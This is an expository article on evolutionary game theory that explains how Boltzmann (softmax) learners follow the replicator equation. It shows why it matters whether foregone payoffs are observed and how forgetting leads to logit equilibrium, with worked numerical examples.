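# The Replicator Equation and Boltzmann-Choice Learning: Why It Matters Whether Foregone Payoffs Are Known

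## The replicator equation and what a learner can know

The replicator equation is a differential equation for how the shares of competing strategies change over time. A strategy gains share when it earns more than the average and loses share when it earns less, and the change is faster when the difference is larger. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation in 1978 as a model of natural selection, and Schuster and Sigmund named it in 1983. Economists and computer scientists later encountered the same equation in models of a single learner who repeatedly faces the same choice and comes to favour what has paid well. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, credit Börgers and Sarin, and Sato and Crutchfield, with that shift from inheritance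 to learning.

The same mathematics applies to a learner, but x_i is now the probability of picking action i on the next occasion, rather than the fraction of a population that uses strategy i. Animals need no information to follow the equation, because those that do badly leave fewer offspring. A learner has to find out what its actions earn, so what it observes after each choice matters a great deal.

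### A game and its payoffs

A game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, use the following payoffs, which represent reductions in the sentence, so higher is better.

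| A player's action | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more than cooperating in both columns, so it strictly dominates cooperating. Cooperating is therefore a dominated action, meaning that some alternative does better whatever the other player does.

A player can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. The natural way to judge an action against a randomising opponent is by its expected payoff. If the other suspect cooperates with probability y, cooperating earns 3y on average and defecting earns 5y + (1 − y) = 1 + 4y. Defecting therefore earns 1 + y more, which is between 1 and 2. From here on, the payoff f_i of action i means this expected payoff, given what the other players are currently doing.

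A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. Here the equilibrium is for both players to defect and earn 1 each, since a player who switched to cooperating would earn 0. No other equilibrium exists, because a dominated action is never a best reply. The dilemma is that both would earn 3 if both cooperated.

### The equation

Write x_i for the share of action i and f̄ for the average payoff, which weights each action's payoff by its share: f̄ = Σ_j x_j f_j. The replicator equation is

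dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

The left side is the rate at which the share changes. The right side is the current share multiplied by the action's excess payoff, the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average. Dividing both sides by x_i shows that growth per unit of share equals the excess payoff.

What distinguishes the two common forms of the equation is where f_i comes from. In the one-population form, members of a single large population meet at random, and a_ij is the payoff to i against j. An individual using i then earns f_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j, so the population's own composition determines every payoff. In the two-player form each player has a separate set of shares, x for the first and y for the second, and each player's payoffs depend on the other's shares:

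dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄), with f_i = Σ_j a_ij y_j

dy_j/dt = y_j (g_j − ḡ), with g_j = Σ_i b_ij x_i.

Here b_ij is the second player's payoff when the first plays i and the second plays j, and ḡ is the second player's average payoff. The two equations are coupled because a shift in one player's strategy changes the other's payoffs. This is the relevant form for two learners who play against each other.

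In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let the first player cooperate with probability x and the second with probability y. With only two actions, the excess payoff of cooperating is (1 − x) times its lead over defecting, which is −(1 + y). So dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + y) and dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(1 + x). Both probabilities fall from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. If they start equal, they stay equal, and the two equations reduce to the one-population form, in which the share of cooperators falls toward zero. Starting at one half, the share initially falls at a rate of 0.375.

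As a model of a population, the replicator equation assumes an infinitely large population, random meetings, no mutation, and growth proportional to the payoff difference, as Roca and colleagues explain. Applying it to a learner requires replacing these assumptions with others.

A rest point of the replicator equation need not be a Nash equilibrium. A population made up entirely of cooperators stays as it is because there are no defectors to multiply, yet universal cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund state that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, and that a rest point is a Nash equilibrium if the shares converge to it from a state with every strategy present. The shares may not converge at all. For standard rock-paper-scissors, where the gain from a win equals the loss from a defeat, Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007) plots closed orbits around the equilibrium.

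### Two actions that pay 3 and 1

Suppose action 1 pays 3 and action 2 pays 1, whatever anyone else does. A sensible learner should end up choosing action 1. Let the learner start by choosing it with probability x_1 = 0.2.

The average payoff is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Action 1's payoff is 1.6 above the average, so its share grows at a rate of 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 per unit of time. Action 2's payoff is 0.4 below the average, so its share changes at a rate of 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.32. The two changes cancel, so the shares still add up to one. After 0.1 units of time, x_1 is roughly 0.232.

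| x_1 | Average payoff | Excess payoff of action 1 | Rate of change of x_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.98 | 0.0198 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 2.98 | 0.02 | 0.0198 |

An action that pays better than average gains share slowly when it is rare, because its large advantage multiplies a small share, and when it is common, because it has already pulled the average payoff up almost to its own.

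Logarithms make the whole path easy to compute. The growth of x_i per unit of share, f_i − f̄, is also the rate of change of ln x_i, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note. Subtracting the equation for action 2 from the equation for action 1 cancels the average, so the log-odds ln(x_1/x_2) rise at the constant rate f_1 − f_2 = 2. They start at ln(0.2/0.8), about −1.39, and reach zero, where the learner is equally likely to choose either action, after 0.69 units of time. The share of action 1 reaches 99 per cent after about 3 units.

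### Constants cancel, and absent actions stay absent

Adding the same constant to every payoff does not change the learner's path. If the two actions paid 103 and 101, the average at x_1 = 0.2 would be 101.4 and the excess payoff would still be 1.6. In a game, the constant can differ from one opposing action to the next. Adding 10 to everything a suspect can earn when the other cooperates raises both of that suspect's expected payoffs by 10y, and their average by the same amount, so the excess payoffs stay the same. Multiplying every payoff by ten, to 30 and 10, would send the learner along the same path ten times as fast.

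We can test a learning rule by adding 100 to all payoffs. If this changes the drift of the learner's choice probabilities in any way other than its speed, the learner is not following the replicator equation.

An action with zero share also stays at zero, even if it would pay more than the actions in use, because the right side of the equation is multiplied by x_i. A share that starts positive can shrink towards zero but cannot reach it in finite time, since its logarithm falls at a finite speed. By contrast, missing strategies can appear under a related equation, the best-response dynamic, in which a few members at a time switch to whatever currently pays best. Hofbauer and Sigmund call that dynamic "innovative" for this reason.

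### Scores and Boltzmann choice

Many models of learning turn past payoffs into present choices in two steps. The learner keeps a score S_i of how well each action i has done, then converts the scores into probabilities of choosing each action.

Scores come in two main types. A cumulative score adds up payoffs. If the learner credits both actions in every round, the scores in the running example are 3 and 1 after one round and 6 and 2 after two, and the gap keeps widening. An averaged score moves part of the way, say a tenth, towards each new payoff. It climbs towards 3 for action 1 and 1 for action 2, so the gap levels off at 2.

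The usual conversion is Boltzmann choice, also called softmax or logit choice, which picks action i with probability proportional to exp(β S_i):

x_i = exp(β S_i) / Σ_j exp(β S_j).

The sensitivity β sets how strongly score differences affect choice. With scores of 3 and 1, the learner picks action 1 with probability 0.55 if β is 0.1, 0.88 if β is 1, and 0.998 if β is 3. Sandholm writes the same rule with a noise level, which is 1/β. A high noise level makes choices almost uniform, and a level near zero makes the best action almost certain. Only differences between scores matter, because a constant added to every score cancels in the fraction. Since an exponential is always positive, a Boltzmann learner with finite scores never drops an action. The replicator equation likewise keeps positive shares positive, and *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (2026) states that Boltzmann choice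 on cumulative payoffs is equivalent to the replicator equation when every action starts with a positive share.

### What the commuter sees

The scores in the last example depend on the learner knowing the payoffs of both actions, but often it does not. For example, a commuter who chooses each morning between a main road and a side road might take the main road on Monday and arrive in 35 minutes, without learning whether the side road would have been quicker. The side road's payoff that morning is a foregone payoff, which is the payoff that an action the learner did not take would have given in that round.

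A commuter whose phone reports the travel times on both the main road and the side road every evening has full feedback, and can update the scores of both roads whichever one they drove. A commuter without such a report has chosen-only feedback, because they learn the travel time only for the road they drove that day. The machine-learning literature calls this bandit feedback, after the slot machine, whose payout only its player discovers.

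*Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) turned this situation into a laboratory game. In each session 18 participants, mostly law and economics students, chose between the two roads 200 times. The main road took 6 + 2n minutes with n drivers on it, and the side road took 12 + 3n. A driver's payoff was 40 minus the travel time. In equilibrium 12 drivers take the main road and 6 the side road, and everyone travels for 30 minutes. In six sessions the participants saw only the travel time on the road they had chosen, and in six others they saw the times on both roads.

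The average split was almost the same under both conditions, with close to 6 drivers on the side road. Drivers who saw only their own road switched more, with an average of 4.8 of the 18 changing road each round, against 4.3 among those who saw both. Selten and colleagues suggest that people who mostly kept to one road occasionally took the other to check conditions there. The difference in switching is modest, and it is significant at the 5 per cent level for medians but not for means. Still, it is what one would expect of people who have to drive on a road to learn about it.

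The game also shows that foregone payoffs can be harder to observe than they seem. Suppose that in equilibrium a driver on the main road reads that the side road took 30 minutes, which implies a foregone payoff of 10. If that driver had taken the side road, it would have carried 7 cars and taken 33 minutes, so the payoff would have been 7. With thousands of cars, this error becomes negligible.

The kind of feedback can matter to a Boltzmann learner from the first round. Suppose actions 1 and 2 pay 3 and 1, cumulative scores start at zero, β = 1, and the learner happens to try action 2 first. With full feedback the scores become 3 and 1, and the learner next chooses action 1 with probability 0.88. With chosen-only feedback the scores become 0 and 1, and the learner next chooses the worse action with probability 0.73. In computer experiments with more elaborate learners, *No Coin Left Behind*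 (2026), which studies how an opponent can extract payoff from a learner, reports clear patterns under full feedback that are less clear when the learner sees only its realised payoffs, probably because of the extra noise.

### From random rounds to a smooth equation

A learner's probabilities jump randomly from round to round, while the replicator equation describes a smooth curve. Mean dynamics connect the two by replacing each random update with its expected value and letting the step size shrink, which leaves a differential equation. Suppose that in every round a learner raises some probability by 0.01 with chance 0.6 and lowers it by 0.01 with chance 0.4. The expected change is 0.002 a round, or 0.2 over 100 rounds, with a typical deviation of about 0.1. If the step is instead 0.0001 and there are 10,000 rounds, the expected change is still 0.2, but the typical deviation falls to about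 0.01 because the random ups and downs largely cancel. In the limit, only the expected change remains. Sandholm similarly builds the mean dynamic of a population by subtracting the expected switches out of a strategy from the expected switches into it, and notes that the approximation is very good over finite periods when the population is large. For learners, *A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games* (2022) gives conditions, among them steps that shrink to zero, under which the random process tracks its mean dynamics ever more closely over windows of any fixed length.

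Whether a learner follows the replicator equation is therefore a question about its mean dynamics. These depend on feedback, because the expected update depends on which scores the learner can update. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example for Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning rule that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. With Boltzmann choice, its mean dynamics consist of a replicator term and a second term that pushes towards uniform choice. That formula is exact for a version in which all the estimates move at the same rate, but only approximate for plain Q-learning, which updates only the estimate of the chosen action.

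## How Boltzmann choice with known payoffs gives the replicator equation

With full feedback, the mean dynamics are easy to find because the learner's own random choices do not affect what it records, so only the opponents' moves can make an update random.

### One round of updating

Suppose each round takes δ units of time, and at the end of it the learner adds δ f_i to the score of every action i, including the actions it did not take. Boltzmann choice sets x_i in proportion to exp(β S_i), so the new score multiplies that exponential by exp(βδ f_i). After rescaling, so that the probabilities add up to one, the new probability of action i is

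x_i exp(βδ f_i) / Σ_j x_j exp(βδ f_j).

The scores no longer appear in the rule, so the learner needs to remember only the old probabilities. Computer scientists call this rule exponential weights or multiplicative weights, or Hedge when the learner observes the payoff of every action. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives it in the same form, with a single learning rate in place of the product βδ.

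The two actions pay 3 and 1. With x_1 = 0.2, β = 1 and rounds of length 1, the weight of action 1 becomes 0.2 × e³, about 4.02, and the weight of action 2 becomes 0.8 × e, about 2.17, so the new probability of action 1 is 4.02/6.19, or 0.65. With rounds of length 0.01, x_1 rises only to 0.2032 in one round. This is a rate of 0.32 per unit of time, the same as the replicator equation gives at x_1 = 0.2.

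The agreement is general. When δ is small, exp(βδ f_i) is close to 1 + βδ f_i, so the numerator is close to x_i (1 + βδ f_i) and the denominator is close to 1 + βδ f̄. Their ratio is approximately x_i + βδ x_i (f_i − f̄). Subtracting x_i, dividing by δ and letting δ shrink to zero leaves

dx_i/dt = β x_i (f_i − f̄),

which is the replicator equation, run at β times its usual speed.

### Where the factor x_i comes from

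A second derivation starts from the softmax formula and makes no assumption, at first, about how the scores move. Write Z for the sum Σ_j exp(β S_j), so that ln x_i = β S_i − ln Z. The rate of change of ln Z is β Σ_j x_j dS_j/dt, because each exponential changes at β dS_j/dt times its own size and makes up a fraction x_j of the total. The rate of change of ln x_i is the rate of change of x_i divided by x_i, so

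dx_i/dt = β x_i (dS_i/dt − Σ_j x_j dS_j/dt).

This holds for any Boltzmann learner whose scores change smoothly. With full feedback and cumulative scores, dS_i/dt = f_i for every action, so the sum becomes the average payoff f̄. *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) derives the replicator equation this way for any number of players, and credits Rustichini with noting the connection for a single learner.

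The factor x_i comes from the exponential, whose slope is proportional to its height. If the score of action i rises by a small amount while the others stay fixed, x_i rises by β x_i (1 − x_i) times that amount. With β = 1, this multiplier is 0.25 for an action with probability 0.5 and 0.0099 for an action with probability 0.01. Under full feedback, the score of a rarely chosen action grows just as fast as it would if the learner always chose it, so this factor does not come from how often the learner tries the action. If the learner updates only the score of the action it took, that frequency enters as an additional factor.

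The converse also holds. Karev (2009), in *Replicator equations and the principle of minimal production of information*, proves that every solution of a replicator equation is a Boltzmann distribution with exponents that change over time, and that every such distribution solves a replicator equation. A Boltzmann learner reproduces a given solution by setting each starting score to (ln x_i(0))/β and then adding each strategy's payoffs to its score.

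For given starting probabilities, the sensitivity β only sets the speed of learning. With β = 0.1, the learner in the running example needs about 30 units of time to reach x_1 = 0.99, while a learner with β = 1 needs 3, but both pass through the same probabilities on the way. A low β makes choices nearly uniform when the scores are fixed, but cumulative scores keep growing, and a large enough gap between them makes the choice nearly certain for any positive β. If old payoffs fade, the scores stop growing, so β does affect where the learner ends up. If two learners with different sensitivities play each other, the difference in speed can change their joint path and even which equilibrium they reach, although the rest points stay the same.

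### The example in scores

With β = 1, the learner that starts at x_1 = 0.2 can have starting scores of −1.39 and 0, since only the gap between them matters. The scores then rise by 3 and 1 per unit of time, so the log-odds rise at the same steady rate of 2 as before.

| Time | Score of action 1 | Score of action 2 | Log-odds | x_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | 0 | −1.39 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.40 |
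| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 4.61 | 2 | 2.61 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 7.61 | 3 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The smooth curve is x_1(t) = 1/(1 + 4e^(−2t)). At time 1 it equals 0.65, the same value that a single round of length 1 produced. Rounds of any length give points exactly on the curve in this example because the payoffs are constant. In a game, the payoffs change as the opponents learn, so a learner that takes large steps can deviate from the curve.

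### What the learner has to know

The derivation used the expected payoffs f_i, which no real learner observes. The mean dynamics depend only on the expected update, so the result still holds if the amount credited to each action equals f_i on average.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm point out that a player who sees the opponents' moves can meet this condition by crediting each action with what it would have earned against those moves. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma faces an opponent who cooperates half the time. When the opponent cooperates, the player credits 3 to cooperating and 5 to defecting. When the opponent defects, the player credits 0 to cooperating and 1 to defecting. The average credits are 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, which are the expected payoffs at y = 0.5.

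Payoffs count as known if the learner sees the payoff of every action after each round, like the commuter whose phone shows both travel times. Such a learner does not need to know the rules of the game, or even that it has opponents. Payoffs also count as known if the learner knows the payoff table and sees its opponents' moves, because it can then calculate what its other actions would have earned. Without the table, seeing the moves is not enough to calculate those payoffs.

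Whether a learner has full feedback can therefore depend on the game as well as on what it observes. The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma above (3, 0, 5 and 1) are all different, so a suspect who knows the table and observes only their own payoff can infer what the other did, and from that the foregone payoff. If two outcomes had the same payoff, the inference could fail.

### Boltzmann choice as a trade-off

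The exponential formula may look like an arbitrary choice, but it solves a simple optimisation problem. A learner that always took the action with the highest score would maximise its expected score, Σ x_i S_i. A Boltzmann learner instead maximises

Σ x_i S_i − (1/β) Σ x_i ln x_i.

The sum Σ x_i ln x_i is the negative of the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. It is lowest when all actions are equally likely and rises to zero when one action is certain, so subtracting it penalises concentrated choices. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the derivative with respect to each x_i equals the same constant at the maximum. This gives S_i − (1/β)(ln x_i + 1) = constant, so x_i is proportional to exp(β S_i).

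With scores of 3 and 1 and β = 1, always choosing action 1 gives an expected score of 3 and zero entropy, for a total of 3. An even split gives an expected score of 2 and an entropy of 0.69, for a total of 2.69. Boltzmann choice, with x_1 = 0.88, gives 2.76 plus 0.37, or 3.13, the highest possible total.

The slope of x ln x becomes infinitely steep as x approaches zero, so putting a small enough probability on a bad action always raises the entropy term by more than it lowers the score. A Boltzmann learner therefore gives every action positive probability.

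When the learner starts from unequal probabilities, it still trades off accumulated payoff against departure from its starting point. The penalty becomes 1/β times Σ x_i ln(x_i/x_i(0)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Karev shows that a replicator solution has the smallest divergence from its start of any distribution with the same averages. Suppose three actions pay 3, 2 and 1, and the learner starts with probabilities of one third each. After one unit of time, its probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and its average payoff is about 2.58. Probabilities of 0.575, 0.425 and 0 would earn the same average, but their divergence from the start is 0.42, compared with 0.27 for the learner's probabilities.

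Mertikopoulos and Sandholm replace the negative entropy with other penalties, while the learner accumulates payoffs as before. With half the sum of squares, ½ Σ x_i², the learner picks the probabilities closest to its scores in ordinary distance. These probabilities follow the projection dynamics, in which an action in use gains at a rate equal to its payoff minus the unweighted average payoff of the actions in use. The log-barrier penalty, −Σ ln x_i, gives a factor of x_i² where the replicator equation has x_i. For the actions that pay 3 and 1, the probabilities change at very different speeds under the three penalties.

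| Penalty | Rate of change of x_i | Time for x_1 to go from 0.2 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ Σ x_i² | f_i − plain average payoff | 0.8 |
| Σ x_i ln x_i | x_i (f_i − f̄) | 3.0 |
| −Σ ln x_i | x_i² (f_i − average weighted by x_j²) | 51 |

All three learners have the same information and the same scores. The replicator equation requires full feedback, cumulative scores and the entropy penalty, and a learner with a different penalty follows a different equation.

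The quadratic penalty is not steep at zero, so a learner using it drops action 2 completely after 0.8 units of time. In a game, the score of a dropped action continues to change as long as the learner sees foregone payoffs, and the learner uses the action again if its score recovers enough. According to Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, learners of this type can go on dropping and bringing back actions forever.

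### What the learner inherits

Because the probabilities of a full-feedback Boltzmann learner obey the replicator equation, theorems about the equation apply to the learner.

Dominated actions die out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff from defecting exceeds the payoff from cooperating by 1 + y, so the log-odds of cooperating fall by at least 1 per unit of time when β = 1. A learner that starts by cooperating half the time cooperates less than 0.7 per cent of the time after 5 units. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that dominated actions die out however the other players behave. If the others learn in the same way, the elimination continues in stages. Once they have almost stopped playing their dominated actions, an action that was only good against those becomes dominated and dies out too. An action that is only weakly dominated, meaning that it is never better than some alternative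 and sometimes worse, can survive, but only if the opposing moves that make it worse die out.

The learner also does nearly as well as the best single action in hindsight. The growth rate of ln x_i is β(f_i − f̄), so the total by which action i has outearned the learner equals the increase in ln x_i divided by β. Since x_i cannot exceed one, this total cannot exceed ln(1/x_i(0))/β. In the running example the limit is ln 5, so a learner that plays forever loses only 1.61 in total compared with always taking action 1. The bound holds even if the payoffs change unpredictably, but it is larger when play happens in discrete rounds. For n actions that start equally likely, payoffs between 0 and B, T rounds and learning rate η, the bound in *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* amounts to ln(n)/η + ηB²T/8. With two actions, payoffs up to 3 and 1,000 rounds, the best learning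 rate is about 0.025 and the bound is about 56, or 0.056 per round.

Learners who start close enough to a strict equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone does worse, converge to it. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm add that under the replicator equation with separate shares for each player, only strict equilibria attract learners in this way. Two learners will therefore not converge to an equilibrium that requires them to randomise.

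How close learners must start to an equilibrium to reach it depends on the game. In the Stag Hunt, each of two hunters chooses between a stag, which pays 5 if the other also hunts it and 0 otherwise, and a hare, which always pays 3. The stag pays more on average if the other hunter chooses it with probability above 0.6. Two learners with the same sensitivity and the same starting probability of hunting the stag both end up hunting it if that probability is above 0.6. If it is below 0.6, both end up hunting the hare, though they would each earn more if both hunted the stag.

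When the players start in different places, one player's strong start can make up for the other's weak one. Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, uses the payoffs to construct a test that guarantees convergence from a given starting point. One of Hirota's examples adds a fourth action, "coordinate", to rock-paper-scissors. Coordinating pays 2 to each player if both choose it and 0 if only one does, while the other three actions average 1 against an even mix of rock, paper and scissors. From one starting point, the first player coordinates with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.96. The second player's probability falls at first, because coordinating is then its worst action, but both players eventually coordinate with near certainty. If instead both start with the same probability of coordinating, below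 one third, and divide the rest evenly among the other actions, coordination disappears. Hirota's test covers a rapidly shrinking share of starting points as the number of actions grows, so it may not cover a particular start in a large game.

These learners settle on the worse outcome even though they have full information. Each knows that switching alone to the better outcome's action would have earned less, given what the other player was doing. Seeing foregone payoffs protects a learner against misjudging its own actions, but it does not help two learners switch together.

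In some games play never settles, but its time average converges. In Matching Pennies each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. Under the replicator equation the players circle this point forever, because the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences from the equilibrium to the players' current probabilities stays constant. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that the time averages converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which all actions are used.

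The gap between two of a player's scores equals its starting value plus t times the payoff difference between the two actions against the opponent's average play so far. Since the divergence is constant, no probability can get too close to zero, so the gap stays within fixed limits. The payoff difference must therefore shrink to zero as t grows. In the long run, all of the player's actions earn the same against the opponent's average play, and the two players' average play approaches an equilibrium. Play itself keeps moving, though, and at any given moment a player may be choosing heads with 90 per cent probability. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) describes the same persistent wandering for no-regret learning in zero-sum games more generally, unless one strategy dominates.

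All of this assumes that players observe payoffs accurately, but *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations* (Bravo and Mertikopoulos, 2014) shows that much of it still holds when their observations are noisy.

### The update as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. A Boltzmann learner's update in each round has the same form, with x_i as the probability of hypothesis i and exp(βδ f_i) as its likelihood. In the running example, the evidence is e², or about 7.4, times as likely under a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.2 as under its rival, so the probability of that hypothesis rises to 0.65.

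Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, pointed out that Bayesian updating has the same form as the discrete-time replicator equation, which multiplies each type's share by its fitness (the average number of descendants per individual) and divides by the population's average fitness. Hypotheses correspond to types, and likelihood corresponds to fitness. Shalizi calls Bayesian updating an especially simple case because the likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on how many believe it, while fitness often depends on the make-up of the population. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) independently sets out the same correspondence.

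The significance of the correspondence between Bayesian updating and the replicator equation is disputed. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) stresses that Bayesian updating is a replicator process but the converse doesn't hold, because many systems grow in proportion to their size and are rescaled without inferring anything. Mutation also breaks the correspondence. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) finds "little more than a match of labels" between the two theories, with no real insight into selection. The analogy has helped the study of Bayesian learning, however, since Shalizi first found his theorems about when Bayesian beliefs converge by thinking of hypotheses as competing replicators.

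For a learner in a game, the question is whether the exponentials of its payoffs are the likelihoods of any actual hypotheses. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat each action as a prediction of what the opponent will do. For each opponent move, they allow a constant to be added to all of the learner's payoffs, since this does not affect the learner's path. The exponentials can be read as likelihoods if, for some choice of constants, each action's exponentials sum to one over the opponent's moves, as probabilities must.

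In the Stag Hunt with β = 1, hunting the stag corresponds to the hypothesis that the other hunter goes for the stag with probability 0.957, and hunting the hare corresponds to the hypothesis that this probability is 0.129. When the other hunter goes for the stag, the evidence favours the stag hypothesis by a factor of 0.957/0.129 = 7.4, or e², where the exponent is the payoff difference 5 − 3. When the other hunter goes for the hare, the evidence favours the hare hypothesis by a factor of e³, where the exponent is 3 − 0. A Boltzmann learner with full feedback therefore updates exactly like a Bayesian deciding between these two hypotheses.

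The reading is not possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting pays more than cooperating against both moves, so whatever constants we add, the exponentials of its payoffs have a larger sum than those for cooperating, and the two sums cannot both equal one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that for a player with two different actions, the reading is possible exactly when neither action dominates the other, even weakly. With more actions the condition is stricter, and it fails for almost every game in which the player has more actions than the opponent.

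### Logarithmic payoffs reverse dominance

In 2005, Ay and Erb proposed another payoff, which has a Bayesian interpretation in every game. It replaces the expected payoff Σ_k a_ik y_k with Σ_k a_ik ln y_k, where y_k is the probability of the opponent's move k. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed in October 2026 that, under this payoff, any strictly dominant action dies out.

The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the reason. In the logarithmic version, an action's payoffs are treated as a list of predicted events. Cooperating has payoffs of 3 and 0, so its list is three cooperative moves by the opponent. Defecting has payoffs of 5 and 1, so its list is five cooperative moves and one defection. If the opponent cooperates with probability 0.5, the likelihoods of these sequences are 1/8 and 1/64, so the evidence favours cooperating by a factor of 8. A longer list of uncertain events is always less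 likely than a shorter list contained in it, so the evidence always favours the action with lower payoffs. From any starting point strictly between 0 and 1, both players end up cooperating. In the Harmony game, where cooperating is dominant, they end up defecting.

Games without a dominant action keep their general pattern, but some details change. In the Stag Hunt, the probability at which hunting the stag becomes worthwhile falls from 0.60 to 0.43. In Matching Pennies, the players still circle, but each circuit takes the same time whatever its width, whereas under expected payoffs wider circuits take longer. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using this difference to tell the two kinds of learner apart by their behaviour.

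The reversal can depend on whether we ignore the order of moves. Five cooperative moves and one defection can occur in six different orders, so a Bayesian who ignores order would multiply the likelihood by 6. With the payoffs above, cooperating stays ahead, because its lead in log-likelihood is never below 1.91 and ln 6 is only 1.79. Adding 20 to every payoff should make no difference to anyone playing the game, but the same correction then favours defecting by 1.98, and the reversal fails for some of the opponent's probabilities.

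A Boltzmann learner that credits its actions with the payoffs they would have earned still defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues model an agent that simulates its opponent before acting, and they leave open whether any learning algorithm has the logarithmic version as its mean dynamics. They also warn against treating the Bayesian version as better, because the mechanism that creates cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma destroys it in the Harmony game.

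## What forgetting adds to the equation

A learner with cumulative scores never forgets, so a payoff from the first round counts as much as the latest one. After a long history, the learner reacts slowly when payoffs change. Suppose the two actions that pay 3 and 1 swap payoffs after 100 units of time, with β = 1. The log-odds of action 1 have reached about 199 by then and start to fall by 2 per unit of time, so the learner needs another 99 units to get back to an even split.

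A learner whose scores fade recovers much faster. Keep full feedback, but let each score lose a fraction λ of its value per unit of time:

dS_i/dt = f_i − λ S_i.

With forgetting rate λ, a payoff's weight in the score halves every 0.69/λ units of time. If the payoffs stay constant, the score levels off at f_i/λ, where new credit exactly replaces what fades. With λ = 1, the log-odds level off at 2, and after the swap the learner returns to an even split in 0.69 units of time.

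### The forgetting term

For any Boltzmann learner, dx_i/dt = β x_i (dS_i/dt − Σ_j x_j dS_j/dt). Inserting the fading scores gives

dx_i/dt = β x_i (f_i − f̄) − λ x_i Σ_j x_j β(S_i − S_j).

The payoffs produce the replicator equation, as before. The remaining part still contains scores, but under Boltzmann choice β(S_i − S_j) equals the log-odds ln(x_i/x_j). Substituting the log-odds, and turning the fraction upside down to absorb the minus sign, gives

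dx_i/dt = β x_i (f_i − f̄) + λ x_i Σ_j x_j ln(x_j/x_i).

The forgetting term raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones. Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield, in *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, interpret it in terms of surprise. −ln x_i measures how surprising it is for the learner to take action i, and the average surprise over all actions is the entropy of the learner's choices. Forgetting favours any action more surprising than average. At x_1 = 0.2, the surprise of action 1 is 1.61 and the average is 0.50, so with λ = 1 forgetting adds 0.2 × 1.11 = 0.22 to the rate of change of x_1.

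| x_1 | Payoff term | Forgetting term | Rate of change of x_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.88 | 0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | −0.046 | −0.026 |

The learner that starts at 0.2 reaches an even split after 0.53 units of time, compared with 0.69 without forgetting, because both terms initially move it toward an even split. It then keeps rising and levels off at 0.88. A learner that starts at 0.99 falls to the same value.

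Adding a constant to every payoff still changes nothing. Multiplying the payoffs by ten still speeds the learner up, but now it also changes how often the learner takes each action in the long run. With payoffs of 30 and 10, it ends up taking action 2 only about twice in a billion choices.

### Logit equilibrium

At rest, β f_i − λ ln x_i must be the same for every action, so x_i is proportional to exp(β f_i/λ). In the running example with β = λ = 1, this gives x_1 = e³/(e³ + e) ≈ 0.88. The resting point depends on β and λ only through the ratio λ/β, which many papers call the exploration rate or temperature.

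| λ/β | Final x_1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.76 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 2.10 |

With λ/β = 1, the learner earns 0.24 less per unit of time than the best action would, and this loss continues forever. A learner with cumulative scores loses at most 1.61 in total from the same start.

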